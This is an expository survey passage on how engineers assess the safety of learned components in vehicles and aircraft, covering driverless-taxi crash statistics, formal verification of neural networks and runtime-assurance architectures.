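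Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, find that assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions from incomplete records, even when they try to use them cautiously. They consider a safety monitor that either allows a car's planned movement or intervenes. Its log might record four failures in 50,000 decisions without distinguishing false alarms from missed dangers. Even a fuller log would not show what would have happened if the monitor had not braked, so engineers have to reconstruct that with a model.

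### Simulation and scenario testing

By 2020 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had driven more than 20 million miles autonomously on public roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. Simulation largely removes the problem of test length. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), revisiting their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible. They argue that the limit then becomes trust in the test equipment and in the "oracle", the part that decides whether each result was correct. For example, simulated miles provide no evidence about how the software handles glare from a low sun if the simulator never reproduces it.

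Scenario testing saves more time by skipping the uneventful miles. Engineers describe a situation, such as a car cutting in ahead, set ranges for speeds, distances and weather, and run selected combinations. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, define the quantity that a safety claim needs as the probability of failure in a randomly chosen scenario:

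$$\theta_{s} = \int I(x)\,Op(x)\,dx$$

Here $I(x)$ is 1 if the car fails in scenario $x$ and 0 otherwise, and $Op(x)$ describes how often that scenario occurs on real roads. Testing the car in difficult scenarios gives information about $I$, but calculating an overall failure rate also requires $Op$.

For example, suppose another vehicle cuts in front of a car on ice on one trip in 100,000, and the car fails in a tenth of these cases. The car also makes one ordinary left turn on every trip and fails on one turn in 10,000. The cut-ins on ice cause one failure per million trips, and the left turns cause 100. Testers looking for hard cases would find the ice problem within a few runs but might never see the left-turn problem. Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither scenario testing nor accumulating miles is always better. They add that scenario testers still lack a sound rule for when to stop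 and a rigorous way to convert a simulator's imperfections into a measure of risk.

A simulated crash rate depends heavily on what the simulator includes. *TeraSim* (2025) tested the open-source driving software Autoware Universe in simulated traffic that behaved naturally enough to estimate a crash rate. It measured about 4 crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 2,000 times the human rate. But it gave the software the true positions of surrounding objects and the true state of the traffic lights. The result therefore covers only planning and leaves out errors in recognising objects, the task developers most often give to learned networks.

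### Crash rates of driverless taxis

Since 2016 the fleets have grown enough to drive real miles on the scale that Kalra and Paddock described. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Its crash counts come from reports that companies must file with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA. The human benchmark comes from police crash records and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo weights it towards the districts where its taxis drive most. Both datasets include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

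| Worst outcome of the crash | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% | 77–85% |

The intervals here are calculated from the crash counts implied by Waymo's percentages, and they treat the benchmark as exact. The interval for serious injuries is the widest because there were only about 3 such crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. There were about 183 crashes with any injury, where human drivers would have had 1,024.

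The results have been stable as the miles accumulated. Waymo (2026) reported reductions of 94 per cent for serious injuries and 82 per cent for all injuries at 220 million miles. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, broke down the first 56.7 million miles by type of crash and found the largest reduction at intersections. In the 2026 data, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against 404 expected. The improvement is much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 against 169 expected, and these now make up almost half of the remaining injury crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across all companies that file reports, without using mileage, and its results are consistent with Waymo's.

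### Objections to the human benchmark

The most common objection is that the benchmark includes drunk drivers, tired drivers and old cars, so a taxi could beat it and still drive worse than a sober person in a modern car. Waymo replies that it is measuring the effect on roads as they are, and that nobody has reliable mileage figures for sober, attentive drivers. Insurance data address part of this objection. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a study of 25.3 million miles found 92 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers overall, and 90 per cent fewer than for drivers of the newest cars. The reinsurer Swiss Re led the study with Waymo, so it is not fully independent.

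Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that are not reported to the police, but this national estimate may not fit each city. Without this correction, the reduction would still be about 74 per cent. The airbag and serious-injury comparisons have no such correction, which probably favours the human drivers.

The benchmark also varies widely between cities. The human rate of injury crashes is 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, while Waymo's rate stays between 0.52 and 0.86 everywhere. The reduction is 90 per cent in San Francisco and 65 per cent in Los Angeles, mostly because the human rates differ. Waymo does not adjust for time of day, and its cities get hardly any snow.

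None of these objections seems large enough to overturn the result for injuries, because the human rate would have to be more than five times too high to erase the difference. The evidence establishes that Waymo's fleet has had a far lower rate of injury crashes than human drivers on city streets in these places. It does not establish that the next software release will be safe, because Waymo pools the miles of all its releases. Waymo says these figures do not decide whether a system is safe enough, and it judges each release separately before deployment.

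### Whether the miles settle deaths

Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. Its total is now very close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure applies only if there are no deaths and the car does not change. It is also based on a national death rate that includes freeway driving and motorcycles.

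If the taxis' true death rate were 80 per cent below that national rate, in line with the reduction in injuries, a test of about 580 million miles would have an 87 per cent chance of showing, at 95 per cent confidence, that their rate is lower. Waymo added about 50 million miles between March and June 2026, and at that pace it would reach that total around the end of 2027. A smaller improvement would take much longer to detect.

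In the meantime, Waymo cites simulations. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver in turn with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. The simulations cover only crashes that human drivers had, so they leave out any that only a driverless car would cause.

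## Proving properties of a trained network

Testing only samples the situations that a system will meet, while a proof can cover all of them if someone can describe them mathematically. A frozen network is a fixed formula, so a program called a verifier can analyse the formula itself instead of trying inputs one at a time. Engineers call this formal verification.

The question always has the same form. Take a network $f$, a set $X$ of inputs and a set $Y$ of acceptable outputs, and show that

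$$f(x) \in Y \quad \text{for every } x \in X$$

A verifier proves this, finds a counterexample (an input in $X$ whose output falls outside $Y$), or stops without an answer. It is sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it would always reach an answer given unlimited time.

For the braking network that estimates grip, $X$ could be every input in which each of the twenty readings is within 0.01 of its value in a recorded stop, and $Y$ every estimate within 0.1 of the network's estimate for that stop. Testing with random noise would probably miss the combination of readings that shifts the estimate by 0.4. A sound verifier would never certify the network as stable on $X$, and a complete one would find an input that violates the limit.

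### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose a network has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 and 1, and computes

$$y = \max(0,\;x_1-x_2) + \max(0,\;x_2-x_1)$$

Each of the two terms is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), like the sixteen in the braking network. We want to know whether $y$ can exceed 1.

Interval bound propagation, the method that takes the least computation, passes a range of values through the network layer by layer. Here $x_1-x_2$ lies between −1 and 1, so the first unit lies between 0 and 1. So does the second, and their sum therefore lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to settle the question. The first unit reaches 1 only when $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0$, and the second only when $x_1=0$ and $x_2=1$, so their sum can't reach 2. The method misses this because it bounds each unit separately, without accounting for their shared inputs. In a deep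 network, this overestimate usually grows with every layer.

Splitting the problem into two cases proves that $y$ cannot exceed 1. If $x_1 \ge x_2$, the second unit is zero and $y = x_1-x_2 \le 1$. If $x_1 < x_2$, the first unit is zero and $y = x_2-x_1 \le 1$.

A third method, linear bound propagation, gets the answer without splitting. It replaces each ReLU with straight lines that lie above and below it. If the number $z$ entering a unit is between $l$ and $u$, with $l$ negative and $u$ positive, then

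$$\alpha z \;\le\; \max(0,z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}$$

for any $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. With $l=-1$ and $u=1$, the upper line is $(z+1)/2$. Writing $z$ for $x_1-x_2$, the two units add up to at most $(z+1)/2 + (-z+1)/2 = 1$. The $z$ cancels because the lines, unlike the intervals, keep track of how each unit depends on the inputs.

Lines cannot always prove a true property. For example, $y$ is never more than $x_1+x_2$, because the difference between two non-negative numbers cannot exceed their sum. But the lines give only $y \le 1$, which is not enough when both inputs are 0 and the sum is 0. To prove the property, we have to split on the sign of $x_1-x_2$.

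Branch and bound combines the two ideas. The verifier first computes bounds for the whole of $X$ and stops if they prove the property. Otherwise it splits the problem in two, either by fixing one unit as on in one part and off in the other, or by cutting the input range in half, and computes new bounds for each part. It discards any part that the bounds prove safe and splits the others again. Fixing one unit tightens the bounds on later units and often determines whether they are on or off. In the worst case, the verifier must still check $2^n$ cases for a network with $n$ units. The braking network would need 65,536 cases, which is easily manageable, but a network with 300 units would need about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

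### Reluplex

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, searched for a counterexample to the property. If the search shows that none can exist, the property is proved. Their method extends simplex, a standard way of finding numbers that satisfy a list of linear equations and limits. Simplex cannot handle a ReLU, which is not linear, so Reluplex represents each one as two variables, its input and its output. The search may temporarily give these variables values that do not match the ReLU function, and it corrects them as it goes.

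Their example is almost the same as the network above. It has one input $x$ between 0 and 1, and its output is $\max(0,x) + \max(0,-x)$. Can the output be between 0.5 and 1? The search starts with every variable at 0 and proceeds as follows:

1. The output has to be at least 0.5, so the search raises it to 0.5.
2. The output is the sum of the two units, so the value leaving the first unit goes up to 0.5.
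3. No ReLU turns 0 into 0.5, so the sum entering that unit goes up to 0.5 as well.
4. That sum equals $x$, so $x$ becomes 0.5. The sum entering the second unit becomes −0.5, which correctly gives 0.

All the values are now consistent, so $x=0.5$ is a solution, and no case split was needed. Reluplex splits on a unit only after repeated repairs have failed, and Katz and colleagues set the limit at five repairs. They often found that after splitting on about a tenth of the units, the tighter bounds determined whether each of the others was active or inactive.

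Earlier specialised tools had managed networks with 10 to 20 hidden units, while Reluplex handled networks with 300. On eight simple questions about such networks, with a limit of four hours each, the best of four general-purpose logic solvers answered two and a commercial optimiser answered three. Reluplex answered all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the method to convolutional networks, the type long used for images.

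### Why no verifier is always fast

Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which makes it as hard as a large family of puzzles that nobody knows how to solve quickly in every case. One of these puzzles is 3-SAT. It has variables that can each be true (1) or false (0), and a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". The question is whether some choice of values satisfies every clause. A single ReLU can compute a clause:

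$$1 - \max\big(0,\; 1 - (a + b + (1-c))\big)$$

The result for a clause is 1 if at least one of its three parts is true, and 0 otherwise. A network that adds up the results for $n$ clauses outputs $n$ only when all of them hold. A verifier that could always determine quickly whether the output can reach $n$ would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

The network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, which the construction has to exclude. The expression that Katz and colleagues print for this step does not exclude 0.5, but the result still holds with a different one. For example, $x - \max(0, 2x-1)$ is zero only when $x$ is 0 or 1, so the property can require it to be zero for every input.

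NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so the networks engineers build may not be difficult to check. The collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues went on to study were fairly easy to verify.

### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its choice depends on the intruding aircraft's distance, direction and heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. Developers first stored the advisories in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a concern for certified aircraft computers. An early prototype replaced the table with 45 neural networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes.

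Each network covers one combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation. It has five inputs, 300 ReLUs in six layers, and five outputs, which score the advisories. The advisory with the lowest score is chosen. As with the lookup tables that Hull and colleagues studied, the developers already had a reference for the right answers. However, a network also gives answers between the table's entries, and running 1.5 million simulated encounters, as in the earlier certification approach, cannot show that all of those answers are sound.

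Katz and colleagues specified ten properties that the networks should have. The third is that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost directly ahead and flying towards the drone, with both aircraft travelling at more than about 960 feet per second. At those speeds they would meet in less than a second, so this property rules out an absurd answer but does not guarantee that the drone can avoid a collision.

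Reluplex proved the third property for all 42 networks to which it applied, in just under eight hours altogether. Of the 171 problems across all ten properties, it proved 130, found counterexamples to 36 and ran out of time on 5.

Counterexamples showed that 35 of the 36 networks violated a property requiring that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is far away and much slower. Katz and colleagues later judged this acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, which in these cases was a turn. The failure was one of validation, because the requirement was wrong. Another counterexample confirmed a disagreement between a network and the lookup table, which simulations had also shown, and the remedy was to retrain the network.

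They also checked, at five arbitrary points, whether small changes to the input could alter the advisory. The time needed rose steeply with the size of the changes allowed. At one point, proving that no change of up to 0.01 in the scaled inputs would alter the advisory took six seconds, while proving the same for changes of up to 0.1 took four hours. Ruling out such sensitivity over all inputs at once requires comparing two copies of the network side by side, which they managed only for small networks.

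### Nine years of faster verifiers

Researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 13 tools. The organisers ran them on rented machines of equal cost and awarded 10 points for a correct answer and −150 for a wrong one. The ACAS Xu benchmark now has 186 problems, because the organisers apply the first four properties to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each. The time limit was 116 seconds per problem.

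Three tools, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT, solved all 186, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to 47. α,β-CROWN, the overall winner, uses linear bound propagation with branch and bound, and runs on graphics processors that can bound many cases in parallel. It also won the year before, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had Anthropic's Claude Code write Vibecheck, the runner-up, over two months. PyRAT comes from the French research institute CEA List.

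The six properties that concern a single network show the change most clearly:

| Situation and required advisory | Reluplex, 2017 | Vibecheck, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | proved in 5.4 hours | proved in 5.9 seconds |
| Intruder far enough away: clear of conflict | proved in 50 hours | proved in 8.4 seconds |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | no answer | disproved in 1.5 seconds |
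| Large vertical separation after "weak left": clear of conflict or weak left | disproved in 11 hours | disproved in 1.3 seconds |
| Intruder nearby after "weak right": strong left | proved in 28 hours | proved in 4.8 seconds |
| Intruder distant: clear of conflict | proved in 5.5 hours | proved in 4.6 seconds |

Better hardware explains some of this, but the methods have also changed. In the third row, the failure to find an answer in 2017 could easily have looked like a slow proof, but the property was false.

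### Harder benchmarks

ACAS Xu has five inputs and small networks. On other benchmarks the winner did less well:

| Benchmark | Problems | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 100% |
| Remaining life of an aircraft part, from sensor readings | 62 | 100% |
| VGG-16, a large image classifier | 18 | 100% |
| CIFAR-100, small photographs in 100 classes | 200 | 80% |
| Challenging certified training, image classifiers | 60 | 63% |
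| Vision transformers on small photographs | 200 | 62% |

Network size explains little of the pattern. VGG-16 has 138 million parameters, while the vision transformers have about 70,000. The pattern depends more on how many units the verifier cannot fix as on or off across all of $X$, and on how complicated the network's other operations are. Transformers contain several operations that are not ReLUs.

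The percentages also depend on how each benchmark's proposers chose its problems. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the CIFAR-100 benchmark and removed the images that a simple method could already verify. The certified-training benchmark uses networks trained to be easy to verify, and deliberately includes 18 problems that α,β-CROWN had failed to solve in 1,000 seconds. Its problems were selected from a set of 60,000, of which only 5 per cent timed out.

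However, training a network to be verifiable makes it less accurate. One of these networks sorts small photographs into ten classes and was trained to resist changes of up to 3 per cent of the brightness range in every pixel. It classifies 57 per cent of the test photographs correctly, and the verifier can guarantee the right answer under such changes for only 35 per cent. These rates are too low for recognising objects in a car.

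### Verifiers that give wrong answers

A regulator who accepts a proof also has to trust the program that produced it. In a competition between such programs, Ladner and colleagues counted 1,135 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Agate, an early version of a new tool with a late bug in how it wrote out counterexamples, gave 955 of them. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94, nnenum gave 58, and the winner gave one.

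The winner's error came on a benchmark designed to catch unsound verifiers. The benchmark's makers trained networks with counterexamples planted where the usual search methods rarely reach, so they know some of the right answers in advance. NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers on the same benchmark.

On most other problems nobody knows the right answer beforehand. If a tool reports a violation, the organisers can check it by running the counterexample through the network. They accept a reported proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. For example, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, while no other tool reported more than 123. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. The transformer benchmark excluded most of the images for which a counterexample was easy to find, so false proofs there would be very hard to detect. ACT may have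 been right, but the competition's results are not enough to confirm it.

Ladner and colleagues propose, as a longer-term goal, that verifiers output each proof in a form that a separate program can check. Several research groups have published ways to do this. Trust would then depend on a small checker rather than a large, fast verifier, and engineers could verify the checker by conventional means.

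### Rounding

Verifiers usually reason about exact numbers, while computers round. In exact arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 is 1. A computer that uses 32-bit floating-point numbers cannot store 100,000,001 exactly, so it rounds it to 100,000,000 and gets 0. If it subtracts first, it gets 1. A proof about a network's exact formula may therefore not hold for the chip that runs the network.

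Katz and colleagues acknowledged that Reluplex itself had this problem. It uses rounded arithmetic for speed. Every 5,000 steps it measures the accumulated error and starts again from the original equations if the error is too large, but this does not guarantee soundness. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) then showed how to find inputs that break the guarantees of two verifiers.

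Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the order and precision of the computer's arithmetic and change their behaviour in response. The networks misled every verifier tested. The researchers also argue that a proof covering the rounded computation takes much more computing to produce.

These networks were designed to deceive, so the result matters most when a developer gets a network from someone it does not trust. In an honestly trained network, rounding usually changes the outputs only slightly, and a developer can probably protect against it by proving the property with a margin. A margin does not help when an output lies almost exactly on the boundary. The competition had to change its rules for such cases in 2026. Earlier editions allowed a small tolerance when checking counterexamples, so one tool could prove a property,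 another could refute it, and both could count as correct.

### From the network to the aircraft

All ten ACAS Xu properties concern a single advisory. Whether two aircraft collide depends on a long sequence of advisories, how the drone responds to each, and what the intruder does. The sequence could therefore end in a collision even if every advisory satisfied all ten properties. Katz and colleagues named this problem as future work.

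*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) analyzed the prototype networks by starting from states in which the aircraft have collided and calculating which earlier states could have led there under the networks' advice. If these include a legitimate starting point, the system is unsafe. The paper rounded the states to a grid to make the calculation feasible, and the prototype networks failed this test.

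Proofs about whole control loops exist for small systems. The 2026 competition included 80 problems about a network that stabilises a simplified drone moving in two dimensions, and two tools solved all of them. The method combines the network and the physics in one large formula that covers both the controller and the drone. In this case the physics was a small neural network trained to approximate the equations of motion. The proof therefore holds only for the modelled drone, and engineers still have to show by other means that the real drone behaves like the model.

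### No formula for a pedestrian

Researchers could write the ACAS Xu properties because the inputs are distances, angles and speeds. A camera image is a list of brightness values, and nobody can write down which lists show a pedestrian. If someone could, developers would program that definition directly instead of training a network. This is the same problem of missing requirements described earlier, and a faster verifier would not solve it.

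Most of the competition's image benchmarks involve an easier problem. The verifier is given a photograph that a person has already labelled and has to prove that no small change to the pixels alters the network's answer. In the vision-transformer benchmark, each of an image's 3,072 numbers may move by one brightness level out of 256. That allows more than 10¹⁴⁰⁰ different images, too many to test, though to a person they all look like the same photograph. The proof does not cover another photograph of the same subject taken a moment later.

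One benchmark applies the same idea to a scaled-down version of YOLO, a widely used object detector. The network passes if at least one of its boxes still identifies the object after any small change. α,β-CROWN solved 66 of the 72 problems.

Some researchers try to describe more meaningful changes. The MetaRoom benchmark calculates how an indoor scene looks as the camera moves, so the property to be proved can refer to the camera's position. The movements it covers are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre. Another benchmark uses a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway from camera images. Researchers put an image generator in front of this network, so the combined network takes as input the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent variations in the surroundings. Nine tools solved all 60 of its problems.

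This puts the specification in terms that an engineer can write and check. But the proof covers only the images that the generator can produce. The generator is also a trained network, and if it has not learned to produce images of a wet taxiway at sunset, the proof does not cover that case.

Formal verification is therefore most useful where the inputs are measured quantities and the requirement is a rule about them. In the benchmark that Collins Aerospace proposed on the remaining life of aircraft parts, for example, some properties require that the estimate change in the right direction when the sensor readings shift. Seven tools solved all 62 problems.

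### Larger models

Language models are hard to verify partly because they have so many possible inputs. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces, there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten pieces. In the worst case, a verifier that can only run the model and look at its answers may have to try them all. The paper concludes that practical verification needs input sets with a structure that a program can exploit, such as the set of all texts that follow a particular grammar.

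A benchmark in the 2026 competition avoids the issue by verifying only the last step. One of its two networks screens questions put to a medical chatbot. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which a small network with 128 hidden units then classifies. The verifier must show that the small network gives the same answer throughout a box that contains various rewordings of a sentence. Two tools solved all 1,080 problems in the benchmark, and more than half of the boxes contained a counterexample. The proof does not cover the language model, so it does not apply to rewordings that the model places outside the box.

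Verifiers usually give up completeness to analyse the large model itself, and *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that the leading tools do this. These tools remain sound, but they return no answer when their bounds are too loose, and more computing time may not help.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies bounds of this kind to GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. It bounds the attention scores, which set how much weight the model gives to each earlier word, when the numbers representing a text vary within a small range. The calculation covers the first two of the model's twelve layers on five samples and takes about a second per sample. It does not bound the words the model produces.

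## Enclosing a learned component in conventionally verified software

When engineers can't prove enough about a network, they can put it inside ordinary software that they can verify, so that the system stays safe even when the network is wrong. NASA's floating limiter did this for one aircraft, the F-15. The general method is called runtime assurance, and much of it descends from the Simplex architecture, a name that the computer scientist Lui Sha and three co-authors proposed in 1998. Sha developed the idea in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*.

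### How Simplex works

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a program that sorts a list. Suppose the fast sorting program is too complicated to verify, while a slow one is simple enough to prove correct. The system runs the fast program, lets it rearrange items but not change them, and checks in one pass that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list, so the output is always correct, whatever the fast program does.

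Commands to a car or an aircraft are harder to check, because often nobody can tell whether a given command is the right one. Simplex checks something weaker, which is whether a simple, verified fallback controller could still recover afterwards. The cycle repeats many times a second:

1. The unverified controller, which may be a neural network, proposes a command.
2. A decision module predicts the state that this command would produce by the next check.
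3. The module works out whether the fallback could keep the system safe from that state onwards.
4. If it could, the command goes through. If not, the fallback takes over immediately.

Switching at step 4 is safe because the previous check established that the fallback could recover from the present state. This argument does not depend on how the unverified controller works, so it still holds after someone retrains the network.

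Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, illustrate the timing with a car heading for a wall. Let $d$ be the distance to the wall, $v$ the speed, $a$ the acceleration that the network requests, $\tau$ the time until the next check and $b$ the deceleration that the brakes can deliver. The module should pass the command only if

$$d \;\ge\; v\tau + \tfrac{1}{2}a\tau^2 + \frac{(v+a\tau)^2}{2b}$$

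The first two terms are the distance covered before the next check, and the last is the stopping distance from the speed the car will have by then. At 20 metres per second, with $b = 8$, a car needs 25 metres to stop. Suppose the wall is 26 metres away, the network outputs an acceleration of 3, and the module checks every tenth of a second. The car could still stop if it braked now, but after accelerating for a tenth of a second it would be 24 metres from the wall and need almost 26 to stop, so the module has to reject the command. A monitor that waited for the car to break a rule would act too late, as NASA's first F-15 monitor did.

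A car's fallback can stop the car, but an aeroplane's has to end in a manoeuvre it can sustain indefinitely, such as flying in a circle. A spacecraft's fallback might aim for an orbit that never meets the other vehicle.

Jumping from acceleration to full braking is hard on passengers and machinery. Newer designs replace a rejected command with the closest one that passes the check, which in this example means braking at about 4 instead of 8 for the next tenth of a second. Hobbs and colleagues describe these filters as smoother than a switch, but more complex and in need of more computing.

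The guarantee also depends on the numbers in the formula. On packed snow, $b$ might be 2, and the car would need 100 metres. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026) makes the same point about spacecraft, where the guarantee depends on the assumed equations of motion, limits on disturbances and thrusters, and a verified set of states to return to.

### Use in aircraft and spacecraft

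The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force began fitting to F-16 fighters in 2014, is a runtime assurance system that encloses a human pilot. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled level and pulled up at 5 g. When that path would come too close to the terrain on the stored map, the system performs the manoeuvre. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. The system recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

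Its designers ranked their requirements as "do no harm", "do not interfere" and only then "prevent collisions". Hobbs and colleagues say this order was critical to pilots' acceptance of the system. Pilots can switch it off, and one said they would probably do so after a single unnecessary pull-up. The designers asked pilots to dive at the ground and recover when they felt they had to. From the results, they set the latest comfortable moment to recover at 1.5 seconds before recovery became impossible. The system waits until after that moment, so an alert pilot should have pulled up by then and never notice it.

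Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example in which both controllers are software. Its normal flight controller was new and sophisticated, while its secondary controller used control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary controller can handle.

Learned controllers have begun to fly in space. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, describe a small satellite on which a network chose where to point a sensor. The network had to keep the sensor within 30 degrees of a target and at least 45 degrees away from the Sun. When the Sun moved close to the target, the network turned the sensor away, which kept it within the Sun limit throughout but eventually caused it to miss the pointing requirement.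 The paper describes software guardrails for such controllers but leaves their performance to later work, so the flight provides evidence about the network and its ground testing but little about enclosing it in verified software.

### The aviation standard for runtime assurance

ASTM International, a standards body, published its first standard on the subject, F3269, in 2017 for unmanned aircraft. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), presents runtime assurance as an alternative to assuring a complex function during its design. ASTM wrote it mainly for unmanned aircraft but says it may apply to aspects of crewed ones.

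*ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, explains the reasoning of the working group that revised the standard. The monitor, the switch and the fallback need the assurance level that the enclosed function would have needed without them. If a wrong output could cause a catastrophe, all three have to meet level A, but the network does not. Developers then check that, for every condition in which they want to use the network, they have a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a fallback that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, they have to build it or forbid operation in that condition.

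One worked example in the standard is an autopilot that keeps learning in flight, a type of learning that the draft aviation standard for learned components excludes. The autopilot's first fallback is conventional software, and its second is the pilot. A stated aim of the revision is to let developers upgrade the enclosed function after certification with few changes to the approval, which would ease the retraining problem.

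Enclosure protects only against dangers that someone has specified. In simulated driving, *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that a monitor for the vehicle's physical safety did not keep the car on its mission when the high-level commands were faulty. Enclosure also adds cost and parts that can fail, and Hobbs and colleagues advise against it when a simple controller could do the whole job.

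### Independence between the network and its monitor

Suppose that a learned controller fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours, and that its monitor misses one failure in 100,000. If the two are independent, the rate of failures that get through is

$$10^{-4} \times 10^{-5} = 10^{-9} \text{ per hour}$$

which is aviation's target for catastrophic failures. Neither part has to be anywhere near that good by itself. By the rule of three, 30,000 hours without a failure would support the controller's figure, and 300,000 test failures, all caught, would support the monitor's. Testing the whole system directly would take three billion hours.

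This is why engineers like to split a safety requirement between two channels. ISO 26262, the standard for cars, lets developers split a requirement at the strictest grade, D, into two at grade B if the elements that meet them are sufficiently independent.

Now suppose that 1 per cent of the controller's failures have a cause that also defeats the monitor. Then the rate is at least

$$10^{-4} \times 10^{-2} = 10^{-6} \text{ per hour}$$

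or a thousand times worse. A better monitor would not help unless it removed the shared cause, because one that caught every other failure would still leave one in a million. To stay near one in a billion, the shared fraction has to be about one in 100,000 or less.

Testing can't realistically show that the fraction is so small. Testers can inject faults, but only ones they have thought of. A fair sample would consist of failures that arose in use. At one failure per 10,000 hours, collecting 300,000 of them would take three billion hours, and the split was meant to avoid testing for that long.

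The case for independence therefore has to come mostly from the design. Two identical copies of a program contain the same mistakes. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, cite experience from nuclear plants, where such shared software faults are the main common-cause concern and deliberately different designs are the established defence. Shared inputs matter as much. If the car's monitor took its value of $b$ from the learned grip estimate, an estimate of dry asphalt on a snowy road would mislead both the controller and the monitor.

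### Safety Nets

The independence problem disappears if engineers can list every input on which the network fails. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) do this in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, a German Aerospace Center study of two simplified collision-avoidance systems, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents. Both systems are related to the ACAS Xu prototype, and for both, a large table already gives the right advisory at every point of a grid.

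They trained networks on the entire table because the networks only had to memorise it. They then ran the networks on every grid point and stored each point where the answer was wrong, together with the correct advisory, in a small lookup table. In use, the software checks the lookup table first and runs the network only if the point is not there.

| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
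| Grid points | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Average share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the lookup tables | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Combined size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The combined system is correct at every grid point, however poor the network, because a worse network only makes the lookup table longer. Christensen and colleagues compare the sizes with the 4 GiB or more that a table-based ACAS X would need. The latest version of one flight computer has 512 MB.

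The horizontal system fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second, while the full standards cover speeds up to 600 knots. A grid for the full ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion points for each network, compared with 53,792 here. The guarantee holds only at grid points. In use, the software rounds each real situation to the nearest point, while the original tables interpolate between points. A 2021 version of the method used formal verifiers to cover the continuous regions between points, but only for a smaller problem.

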